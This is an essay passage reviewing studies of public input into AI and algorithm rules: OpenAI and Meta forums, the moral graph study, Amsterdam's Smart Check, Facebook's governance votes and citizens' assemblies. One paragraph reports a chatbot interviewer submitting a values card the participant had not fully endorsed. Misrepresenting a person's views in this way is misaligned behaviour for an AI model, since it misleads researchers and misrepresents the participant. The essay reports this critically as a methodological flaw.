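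Hitzig and colleagues also stress that the criteria represent participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that a higher score isn't always better. They offer the criteria as a way to measure and debate behavior, so the people who wrote them have no guarantee that any model will follow them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that many changes to the Spec since 2024 came from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and attempts to gather democratic input. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from different departments approves the final version, but the public has no vote.

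### Was it fair to the values that lost?

OpenAI also supported a study that did ask participants to judge the result. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

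A chatbot then interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when answering and summarized this on a "values card", which they could correct. The aim was to find the concerns behind people's slogans.

Next, participants read short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. In the homework case, they thought a person became wiser by moving from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity. Whenever a majority agreed that a move made someone wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

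The researchers ranked the values using PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value ranks high if people judge it wiser than other values, and higher still if those values were themselves judged wiser than others. A value that few people mention can therefore rank high. "Informed autonomy", the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more people gave their judgments.

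Afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants said they felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own value next to one that people had judged wiser and one that people had judged less wise. 89 percent said their value had ended up in a fair position.

Of these exercises, this one came closest to measuring losers' consent, but it was an easy test. Participants saw a value that had beaten theirs and another that theirs had beaten, a consolation that people who lose a referendum don't get. The 89 percent also includes people whose values did well. And participants were asked about a position in a diagram, so accepting the result required no sacrifice.

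It is also unclear what the 89 percent measures. The main text describes a question about fairness, but according to an appendix, people whose value lost endorsed the winning value ahead of their own in 89 percent of cases. Those would be very different findings, because someone who has come to prefer the winning value has been persuaded and no longer really counts as having lost.

The persuasion may have come partly from the method. The researchers had instructed the language model that wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and say they don't know by how much.

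Another problem is that the chatbot could submit a value the participant hadn't fully endorsed, as it did in one published interview. The participant wrote that the girl would be committing murder. After several questions, the chatbot produced a card saying that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging someone to follow another religion would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the exercise was meant to find values for training models in general. The participant repeated the condition, and the chatbot submitted the card anyway. If other participants had similar misunderstandings, some of them felt well represented by values they hadn't fully endorsed.

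Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises with 300 Americans each, one of them a repeat of the exercise by Huang and colleagues. People who had made the moral graph gave higher ratings than the Polis participants on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. This comparison is useful for choosing between methods of consultation, but the ratings may be higher simply because people feel more attended to in a personal interview than when voting on a page of statements. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, people who had talked to an AI interviewer felt more heard but were not significantly more willing to comply.

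The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph. They said a full test of legitimacy would have to include public opinion about how such a model behaves, and that they didn't know whether users would prefer the model.

### A weekend of discussion with Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, has put more emphasis on discussion. In October 2023 it held a Community Forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Over a weekend, they met in small online groups to discuss 38 proposals for chatbots, and they put questions to experts. They had briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, and filled in the same survey before and after the discussions.

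Participants in all four countries rated the value of the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 40 to 60 percent. The share who thought AI has a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in each country. But like the Mechanical Turk workers who read positive comments from experts, participants may have come to see AI more favorably because of what they learned, not because they had a say.

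The forum had a control group of 1,108 people, which makes it stronger than most of these exercises. But the control group also gave their opinions on the proposals when they filled in the surveys. Comparing the groups can therefore show what the weekend added, but not the effect of being asked for an opinion.

The participants were also unusually willing to join. Of the 16,344 people the polling company interviewed, a third were interested and fewer than one in ten took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and say the results therefore apply to each country's whole population. But weighting can't correct for this kind of self-selection.

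Discussion did not make disagreement disappear. One question was whether people should be able to use a chatbot to help with their relationships, for instance to write romantic messages, without telling the other person. These were participants' positions after the weekend:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other person need not know | 18.6% | 13.6% | 11.1% | 19.9% |
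| In the middle | 12.0% | 9.7% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Only if the other person knows | 64.5% | 69.9% | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| Don't know | 4.9% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

After the discussions, the minority who would allow secrecy grew by 4 points in the United States and shrank by 5 points in Spain. Only the Spanish participants' average position changed more than chance could easily explain.

The forum produced opinions on proposals, not a set of rules or a model. Meta says it works with teams across the company so that the findings inform product and policy decisions. According to Broxmeyer (2024) in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta published the results partly so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies, a website about digital participation, that the company's commitment was "very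 real", but that it was still working out how best to bring such input into its system. Participants therefore had little way of knowing which of their opinions would affect Meta's decisions.

Meta held another forum in October 2024 about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to Meta, it involved 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The countries in Meta's first forum on AI were mostly Western.

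### When almost everyone agrees

The highest levels of agreement come from an exercise that asked the public only about goals. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues argue in *Chain of Alignment* (2024) that people often disagree about rules because they predict different effects. Two people may both want a chatbot to keep a suicidal user alive, but one thinks it should always give a hotline number and the other thinks this would end the conversation.

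The researchers therefore split the work between the public and experts. About 600 Americans helped produce and vote on goals for conversations about mental health, and seven mental health experts refined the goals between the two rounds. The experts then helped develop rules for reaching the goals. Between 96 and 98 percent of the public supported each final set of goals, and support was at least 92 percent in every subgroup the researchers examined, including groups defined by religion and political party.

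An earlier exercise using a similar process asked the public about a policy for how a chatbot should behave on mental health, and 76 percent supported it, compared with 96 percent for the goals in this one. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher this time because goals are easier to agree on than policies. They are probably right, but that makes support for the goals weak evidence of how many people would support the rules.

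The link between the rules and the goals was looser than the first figure suggests. For each rule and goal, the researchers took the share of experts who thought the rule would help and subtracted the share who thought it would hurt. The average was 0.35, as it would be if 50 percent of experts thought a rule would help, 15 percent thought it would hurt and the rest saw no effect. So some experts doubted that particular rules would advance the goals, and the public never voted on the rules.

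### Agreement, satisfaction and acceptance

These exercises measured whether people agreed with a rule or were satisfied with taking part. Neither agreement nor satisfaction shows that people will accept what a model does to them.

People usually agree to a rule before it works against them. Someone can support the principle that a chatbot should be careful with medical advice, and then be furious when it won't tell them how much fever medicine to give a child. They may still think the principle is right, but believe that the model misapplied it or that their case deserves an exception. They will sometimes be right that the model misapplied it, since OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. So even people who agreed completely with the rules would have good reason to reject some decisions.

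People may be satisfied with a forum because they met interesting strangers, learned how chatbots work or were pleased that a large company had asked for their opinion. As in the Swedish classrooms and in Freetown, they can think better of a process without becoming more willing to accept or obey its results. A rating of 8 out of 10 for a weekend of discussion is a good reason to hold another one, but we can't infer from it that participants will accept a chatbot's refusal.

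People can accept a chatbot's decisions without having had a say in its rules or considering them legitimate. Most users have never read their chatbot's rules or been asked about them, and many presumably accept a refusal because they didn't care much about the request. A company would be wrong to count this acceptance as support for its rules.

Abiri argues that people may reject even an AI system that works well if they can't see who wrote its rules, why the rules bind them or how to get a decision reviewed. On this view, the lower bias that tests found in Huang and colleagues' model is a real benefit, but users would still have to recognize the process behind the model as legitimate.

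To measure acceptance, researchers have to observe people who disagree with a rule when it affects them. Some had already turned up in Meta's forum, where about a fifth of American participants thought users should be able to get a chatbot's help with a relationship without the other person knowing. A chatbot that followed the majority would refuse to write their love letters unless the recipient knew. The researchers could have given this chatbot to those participants and to people in the control group who shared their view, then counted how many in each group tried to get around the refusal.

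## When does asking for input lower acceptance?

Asking people for their views can make them less accepting of a decision if they then get a bad result and conclude that nobody listened. Few experiments have looked for this effect, and in some other experiments people thought more highly of a process or an authority when they could give their views, even though those views changed nothing.

AI companies have reason to care which result applies to them, because they usually keep the final decision. OpenAI, for example, turned down some of the rule changes that came out of its survey.

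### The frustration effect

*When Voice Matters* (Bashshur and Oc, 2015), a review of research on speaking up at work, describes a series of experiments that the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues reported in 1979. Some participants could give their opinion and others could not, and they then received either a fair or an unfair share. Participants who had given their opinion rated the decision and the procedure as fairer than the others did when the share was fair, but as less fair when it was unfair. Researchers call this reversal the frustration effect.

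On this account, being ignored frustrates people only if they also get a bad result. According to the abstract of the original 1979 article, however, voice backfired when participants learned that a co-worker also thought the result was unfair. Hearing someone else agree may make people more confident that their grievance is justified. If so, chatbot users could be especially prone to frustration, since they can read one another's complaints within hours of an unpopular change.

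The effect may extend to behavior. Bashshur and Oc cite a 1996 study in which people's output was 41 percent lower when others ignored their views than when others acted on them. But that comparison doesn't show whether being ignored is worse than having no chance to speak, because it doesn't include people who had no such chance.

*Voice Content* (Menke, 1990) has the same limitation. In this experiment, 104 American students reacted to a simulated performance appraisal. They thought the procedure was fairer when their comments seemed able to affect the result and when the person in charge treated them well. The experiment varied only these two things, so it doesn't show whether people prefer having no say to having a say without influence.

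People who have a voice in a decision usually see it as fairer. Bashshur and Oc report two analyses that pooled many workplace studies. In both, voice correlated at about 0.5 with seeing the process as fair, and less strongly with seeing the outcome as fair (0.20 in one analysis and 0.34 in the other). But researchers in this field usually measure whether people had a chance to speak, not what happened afterwards. Bashshur and Oc found at most three studies in the field that looked at ignored voice, so the averages provide little evidence about sham consultation.

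### Why powerless voice sometimes helps

In the 1990 experiment on work goals, students who spoke only after the experimenter had set the goal still rated the procedure fairer than did students who never spoke. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, an economic experiment, found that people who could state their opinion before a decision acted more kindly toward the authority afterwards, whatever it had decided.

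These results could fit with the frustration effect if the effect depends on what people expect. A student who speaks after the experimenter has set the goal has little reason to expect it to change. Someone who accepts an invitation to help write a company's rules expects some influence, and will be more disappointed if their input changes nothing. The students also had little to be angry about, since a demanding work goal is at most a minor injustice.

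Suspicion probably lowers acceptance too. People have more reason to question the motives of a company that rejects their proposals than those of an impartial decision-maker who rules against them. The company may save money by rejecting the proposals, so people may suspect it had made up its mind before it asked.

Suspicion would also help explain why asking people for input that has no influence can be worse than not asking them. If people valued giving input only because it might change the result, giving useless input would only waste some of their time. Those who end up angrier than people nobody consulted probably take being ignored as an insult or as evidence of bad faith.

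An authority can reduce this suspicion by giving reasons. Greenberg (1990) notes that people judge how fairly they were treated partly by the explanations they get for their outcomes, not only by how those outcomes compare with other people's. A company could tell participants which proposals it rejected and why, so they can judge the reasons.

Losing repeatedly may add to the frustration, as the Irish mock referendums suggest. Putting more effort into giving one's views may also add to it, which could explain why trust rose less among the interviewed losers in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues. But neither experiment included people without a vote, so neither can show that losing after having a say is worse than never having one.

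Researchers would have to vary expectations, motives, reasons and repeated losses separately to find out which matters most. Companies can most easily control what they promise. A company that has already decided to ban erotic content, for example, could say so and ask only about undecided matters.

### Comments that disappear

Governments also ask the public to comment on AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared these requests in three countries. Australia asked about safe and responsible AI, Colombia about a draft roadmap for adopting AI, and the United States about AI models whose weights anyone can download. These requests concerned government policy, not the rules of a particular AI system.

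| | Period for comments | Comments | What the government published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | 510 | A response that linked concerns to planned measures |
| Colombia | January 29 to February 6, 2024 | 73 | A final roadmap that described the comments as an improvement but did not mark any changes |
| United States | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | 326 | A report that mentioned the comments but did not show how they had influenced it |

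The American total is about one comment per million people. Answering in full meant responding to nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia's ministry didn't attach its draft to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft.

Aaronson and Moreno placed each country on a scale that runs from informing the public to letting it make the final decision. All three governments informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments. Aaronson and Moreno rated none of them at the next level, "responsive", because they concluded that none had really changed its policies in light of the comments.

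This judgment seems harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary expert group to help design AI safeguards after submissions called for specialized oversight. Colombia's ministry told the researchers its technical team had analyzed the comments and worked relevant ones into the final document. That may be true, since a comment can change a sentence without anyone recording it. But people who commented can't feel that the ministry listened unless they see what changed.

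Aaronson and Moreno argue that such consultations are unlikely to build trust in AI or in how governments regulate it. They didn't survey the people who commented, so they can't show that the process made anyone less trusting. Many people may have expected little. In a survey they cite by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, an average of only 32 percent of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation. Low expectations could protect governments from a frustration effect, but they could also discourage people from commenting.

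### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, people who objected to an algorithm could clearly see what the city did with their advice. The city began designing the algorithm, Smart Check, in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and the Pulitzer Center also published their account as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

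Applicants had a lot at stake, because investigators could demand their bank records and, in some cases, visit their homes unannounced. The Netherlands was recovering from a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles.

In the fall of 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council was still opposed after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop, saying the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council then withdrew from the project.

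The city made some of the changes the council wanted. It reduced the number of variables in the algorithm and removed some that could lead to discrimination, including age. According to an account of the project on Openresearch.amsterdam, the team also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But the city did not follow the council's main advice, which was to abandon the algorithm.

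When Amsterdam tested its first model in May 2022, it found a bias against migrants. The figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show how hard the problem was to define. The model flagged 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch citizenship, about 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, about 14 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants therefore had a higher risk of a needless investigation, but flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, in 40 percent of cases compared with 33 percent.

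The city chose to equalize the first of these, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. To do this, it changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from different nationalities, and in tests most of the gap disappeared. But choosing what to equalize depends on values as well as statistics. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, worried that all the technical checks had obscured political questions, such as what counts as bias.

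In 2023 the city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports analyzed figures from the city and found instead that investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

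Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

The evidence from this case doesn't show that ignoring the council members' input destroyed their trust. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, told the reporters that the group had distrusted the algorithm from the start. Nobody measured the members' trust before and after the meetings, or compared it with the trust of welfare recipients whom the city hadn't consulted. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it and thought its members feared another scandal.

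### Participation-washing

Critics argue that a consultation like this can do harm even if nobody feels frustrated. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", which means using people's involvement to make a system look more ethical or democratic than it is. They also point out that many people already contribute to machine learning without recognition, for instance by producing training data. They want organizations to treat participation as work, fit it to each setting and build lasting relationships with the people involved, rather than consult them once.

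This criticism is different from the warning about frustration. Sham consultation frustrates people who recognize it, but those who don't may accept a system they would otherwise have resisted. A company that only wanted higher acceptance could then consider the deception a success.

The usual reply is that limited consultation still finds errors, and the Amsterdam case partly supports this. The Participation Council had no veto, but it got the city to remove age from the algorithm, which could matter a great deal to someone whose age would have raised their risk score. But the council did not prevent every kind of discrimination, and statistical tests, rather than the council, revealed the biases by nationality and sex. A city that wants to find errors therefore needs both consultation and statistical tests, because welfare recipients may object to a variable that engineers consider harmless,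 but nobody can spot a 22 percent difference in error rates by reading a list of variables.

Critics could answer that small corrections help a bad project survive. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, participation played a crucial role in developing Smart Check, and the council identified variables that might discriminate. The city could use the council's advice to improve the algorithm while rejecting its advice to stop. Whether this was participation-washing depends partly on whether the city would have stopped if the council had given a good enough reason. If a consultation can change a project's details but not the decision to go ahead, it should not count as evidence that the people consulted support the project.

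### When people are right to refuse

Lower acceptance can also mean that a consultation worked. People who learn how a system makes decisions may find a flaw and reject the system because of it, without losing trust in the authority that consulted them.

Suppose a city consults 100 people about a sound algorithm and another 100 about a faulty one. At first, 60 people in each group would accept their algorithm. After studying it, 75 accept the sound one but only 30 accept the faulty one. Average acceptance has fallen from 60 to 52.5 percent, but people have become much better at judging whether their algorithm is sound. If the city looked only at the average, it would conclude that the consultation had failed.

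Frustration and justified refusal should also have different later effects. People who have lost trust in the city may start doubting its other decisions, and fixing the algorithm may not restore their trust. People who reject an algorithm because of a flaw should accept it more readily once the city has fixed the flaw. Researchers could give a second group the same information without asking for its views. If people whose advice the city ignored accepted the algorithm less than this group did, the difference would be due to the consultation rather than to what they had learned about the algorithm.

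Some people object to any use of an algorithm, and no correction will satisfy them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research on what benefit recipients think about AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. The article recommends involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems, and warns that governments could otherwise lose these groups' trust. But involving people who oppose the system itself may mainly make their opposition better informed.

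The pilot supported much of the Participation Council's case. The council had warned of discrimination and said the algorithm would add little value. The city then found bias, and Lighthouse Reports found hardly any improvement in accuracy. Supporters of Smart Check could reply that the model needed more work. De Koning wanted about another year of testing, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged an application, though the bias would have been harder to fix.

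Rejecting the algorithm also meant going back to relying on caseworkers, although Amsterdam's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When reporters asked van der Vliet about this, she said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

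## Does the effect reach people who did not take part?

People who only hear that others had a say tend to think the process was fairer, and they may be slightly more willing to accept the result. The effect can't reach people who never hear about it, who are likely to be nearly all the users of a very widely used AI product.

Amsterdam's Participation Council had 15 members, so most of the city's welfare recipients had no direct part in its advice. To deal with this, an organization can either try to get nearly everyone to take part or involve a few people and hope that the rest trust them.

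### Facebook's votes

In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they had left the site. After users and privacy groups protested, the company backed down and offered all users a vote on its rules.

Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos describe the system in *A Democracy called Facebook?*. Facebook published each proposed change and invited comments. If a proposal received 7,000 comments, users had seven days to vote on it, and the result was binding only if 30 percent of active users took part. Formally, this gave users decision control over general rules, unlike the AI companies' exercises.

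Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook published 12 proposals and held three votes:

| Vote | Votes cast | Active users | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | About 200 million | 0.32% | 74% for the new rules | Adopted the new rules |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | Over 900 million | 0.04% | 87% for the old rules | Adopted the new rules |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 1.06 billion | 0.06% | 88% for the old rules | Adopted the new rules, which ended voting |

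*Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (Ortutay, 2009) reported that the first vote needed about 60 million voters to be binding and drew roughly 1% of that. Facebook followed the result anyway. In June 2012, it pointed out that a vote below the threshold was only advisory, and adopted changes that most voters had rejected. It did the same in December. Facebook kept to its published rules, but users could see that, of the three votes, it had followed only the one whose result it wanted.

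Schrage, a Facebook vice president, stressed in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that less than 1 percent of users had voted, and said that users' comments had already led the company to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and data sharing. Schrage had earlier complained that the voting system "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality", according to GBH's *Yet Another Shift in Facebook Policies Raises Privacy Concerns* (2012).

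Many users said they hadn't known about the last vote. Facebook had emailed more than a billion people, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. But Engelmann and colleagues analyzed 5,269 comments from around the time of the vote and found that some people had discovered the email in a spam folder after voting closed. The researchers also point out that Facebook knew how to raise turnout. In a 2010 experiment on 61 million users, its messages had increased voting in the American congressional elections, but it didn't use similar methods for its own votes.

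Voting also took effort. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) estimated that it took an hour just to work out how the new documents differed from the old ones. About 318 million people would have had to vote to reach the threshold in December 2012. If each had spent an hour on it, the total would have been about 159,000 years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year.

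The 30 percent turnout threshold gave people reasons not to vote. The proposed changes would go through unless turnout reached it, so users who liked the changes could help them most by staying away, while a user who disliked them needed more than 300 million others to vote. We can therefore infer little from the 88 percent vote against the changes about what the billion users who did not vote thought.

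A lower threshold would have made the vote binding, but it would also have let 589,141 people overrule the company on behalf of a billion. These people were far from a random sample. Many of the comments around the vote were legal declarations copied by people who misunderstood who owned their data. Users who hadn't voted might not have found rules chosen this way any more legitimate than the company's.

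Nobody measured whether voting made users more willing to accept the rules. Only about one user in 1,600 voted, so even if voting had raised acceptance among voters by a full standard deviation, a very large effect, the average across all users would have risen by about 0.0006 standard deviations.

### Trusting a panel of strangers

The other approach is a minipublic, a small group of citizens who study an issue and make recommendations. They are usually chosen by lot to mirror the population. Only a few people have to spend time on it, but everyone else has to trust people they didn't choose and can't vote out.

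Kim and colleagues tested this with their South Korean sample in March 2023 and published the results in April 2026. Respondents read about two imaginary local decisions, to spend more on a public park and to merge schools, and said whether they supported each one. They then read that the local government had either made the decision without public participation or consulted a citizens' forum, and rated how legitimate, fair and appropriate the process was.

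The forum raised these ratings for both decisions, among opponents as well as supporters. The gain came mainly from people hostile to elites, for example those who agreed that elected officials talk a lot but don't act. The forum had no detectable effect on people with a more positive view of elites, though they made up less than 3 percent of the sample. It also had a larger effect on people with little trust in political institutions.

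This result is encouraging for organizations that many people distrust, which may include AI companies. But the respondents distrusted politicians, and the forum gave other citizens some influence over politicians. If a company picks the participants, sets the questions and decides what to do with the answers, people who distrust the company may distrust its forum too.

The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of a forum. People in the other group read that the public had played no part, and their annoyance at this could explain some of the difference. A chatbot's users normally read nothing about how its maker chose the rules.

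Kim and colleagues emphasize that they measured perceived legitimacy, not acceptance, and that the decisions affected other places. A respondent could approve of how another town had merged its schools and still fight a merger in their own town. The researchers also note that people may want others to have a say without wanting to spend their own time on it. If so, the low turnout in Facebook's votes doesn't show that users would have been indifferent to a well-run panel.

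### When the panel's advice goes unheeded

In an Irish experiment, *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) measured acceptance among people who disagreed with a decision. They asked 1,309 people whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week to replace most other benefits, then told each person that the final decision had gone against their view. The researchers randomly varied whether parliament or a referendum had made the decision, whether a minipublic had considered the question first, and what it had recommended.

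The table shows how much each feature raised the losers' ratings, on scales from 0 to 10:

| | Perceived fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A minipublic, whose advice prevailed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| A minipublic, whose advice did not prevail | +0.45 | +0.14 |
| A referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

On average, a minipublic raised perceived fairness by 0.27 standard deviations and acceptance by 0.14 standard deviations. When the minipublic's advice did not prevail, acceptance rose by 0.14 points (about 0.05 standard deviations), which could easily be due to chance. As in South Korea, people with little political trust responded most.

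Germann and colleagues conclude that minipublics help mainly when decision-makers follow their advice. That is plausible, but the study's design allows another explanation. Every respondent was on the losing side, so the minipublic had always disagreed with the respondent when parliament followed its advice, and had always agreed with the respondent when parliament rejected it. People may therefore have accepted the loss more readily because ordinary citizens had studied the issue and reached the opposite conclusion, not because parliament followed those citizens' advice. If so, a company could gain more by publishing a panel's reasons than by promising to follow its advice.

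The referendum raised acceptance about twice as much as a minipublic whose advice was followed. The referendum was imaginary, so the respondents hadn't voted in it, but as Irish citizens they could picture themselves doing so. The effect was also much larger than in Sweden, where people who lost a referendum on begging were hardly more accepting than people who lost when the municipal council decided. Ireland held 19 referendums between 2000 and 2022, so Irish people may be more used to losing them.

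Decision-makers often reject or change what minipublics recommend. According to Germann and colleagues, the French government rejected 53 percent of the recommendations of a national citizens' convention on climate and modified or watered down another 37 percent, leaving 10 percent intact. *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness, and legitimacy beliefs* notes that most experiments have described a somewhat idealized minipublic, and cites other research in which people saw a decision as less legitimate when a minipublic's recommendations were ignored than when there was no minipublic. The frustration effect may therefore extend to people who were never consulted.

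### People like me

Outsiders may trust a panel because they think its members are like them. In March 2019, researchers at Queen's University Belfast brought together a panel of 49 people for a day to discuss Northern Ireland's constitutional future. A few months later, 1,018 other people in Northern Ireland answered a survey about the event. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the panel's members 6.1 for similarity to themselves and politicians 2.5.

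People who saw the members as more like themselves were also more willing to accept the panel's conclusion, which favored staying in the United Kingdom. Each extra point of similarity went with 0.57 points more acceptance, on a scale from 0 to 10, after allowing for whether respondents wanted to stay. But this is a correlation, and people who already liked the idea of citizens' panels may have been more likely to say that the members resembled them.

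People on both sides of the constitutional question thought it fairly important for the panel to include both unionists and nationalists, but cared much less about including politicians. So outsiders may not need panel members to resemble them closely, as long as they see the members as ordinary people. A chatbot user would compare the panel with the company's staff, who may seem even less like the user than politicians do.

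The organizers had deliberately kept the event out of the media, so almost nobody who took the survey could have known about the panel before the researchers described it to them.

There is less evidence about how minipublics affect the wider public outside such surveys. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2021) reviews 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, of "spillover effects", its term for lasting effects on minipublic members and any effects on other citizens. Some findings were consistent enough to suggest that both kinds exist, but the reviewers considered most of the findings tentative because there was so little evidence.

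### How few people hear about it

In the survey experiments, unlike in real consultations, the researchers told every respondent about the public's involvement. The Irish respondents first read an explanation of how a citizens' assembly works, and the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or rushed through the survey.

Ireland is also an unusually favorable place for a minipublic to get public attention. Its national assemblies have debated prominent issues such as abortion and received wide media coverage. Even so, only about two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the Citizens' Assembly that met from 2016 to 2018, and about half could identify the main features of a minipublic.

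A consultation about a chatbot will probably be much less famous. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 percent of users have heard of it and that it raises their acceptance by 0.3 standard deviations. If it has no effect on anyone else, the average gain is

0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 standard deviations

A standard rule of thumb shows how hard this would be to detect:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

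To have about an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance, an experiment needs about 16 ÷ (difference)² people in each group. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 is the cutoff for that significance level and 0.84 is the cutoff for that chance of success.) For a difference of 0.015, that is 16 ÷ 0.000225, or about 71,000 people in each group.

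The table repeats the calculation for other levels of awareness, still assuming a gain of 0.3 among those who have heard of the process:

| Share who have heard of it | Average gain | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in a survey experiment | 0.3 | 178 |
| 67%, as with the Irish assembly | 0.2 | 400 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 4,400 |
| 5% | 0.015 | 71,000 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 1.8 million |

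These figures may well be too optimistic, since 0.3 is about twice the average gain in acceptance that Germann and colleagues found. If the gain were 0.14, as they found, and awareness were 5 percent, the average gain across the whole group would be 0.007, and researchers would need about 327,000 people in each group to detect it.

A large AI company could recruit that many users, so the more serious problem is that the gain is tiny. More than a billion people use AI, but the best-known company exercises each involved roughly 1,000, or about one participant for every million users. If every participant told 100 different people, only 100,000 would hear about the exercise from a participant, or 0.01 percent of a billion. To reach 5 percent, each participant would have to tell 50,000 people.

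Important effects may also not show up in the average. If the few people who have heard of a consultation include journalists and regulators, their opinion of it may affect how others treat the company. People who hear about it may react badly, for example if they learn that the company ignored the results.

Instead of relying on the news, a company could add a line to its chatbot's refusals saying that a panel of users helped write the rule. Everyone the rule affects would then learn about the panel when it matters to them, just as newcomers to r/science learned the rules in the discussion where they were about to comment. Some users might accept the refusal more readily, but others might think the company was using the panel to avoid blame.

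### Assemblies for AI

In autumn 2026, several writers argued for giving citizens' assemblies a much larger role in governing AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026) propose a global assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang start from the fact that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both just called for slower progress, but neither company could easily slow down alone. The companies fear losing to each other, and so do the American and Chinese governments. They compare this to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others.

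Suppose that slowing down together is worth 10 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each rival should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 30 percent likely to do so. If they have good enough reasons to believe each other, they can both slow down without a world government forcing them to.

Landemore and Tang say that this requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Outside evaluators can check what companies are doing, but the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they use, so a rival government has little reason to be reassured. It might find an assembly that no company or government controls more convincing.

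Few people hear about most consultations, but that matters less here because the assembly would mainly have to convince a few companies and governments. However, experiments on parks and basic income don't show whether officials in Beijing or Washington would believe the assembly. The stag hunt is also the wrong comparison if a government values being ahead more than a shared slowdown, because that government would keep racing even if it trusted its rival completely.

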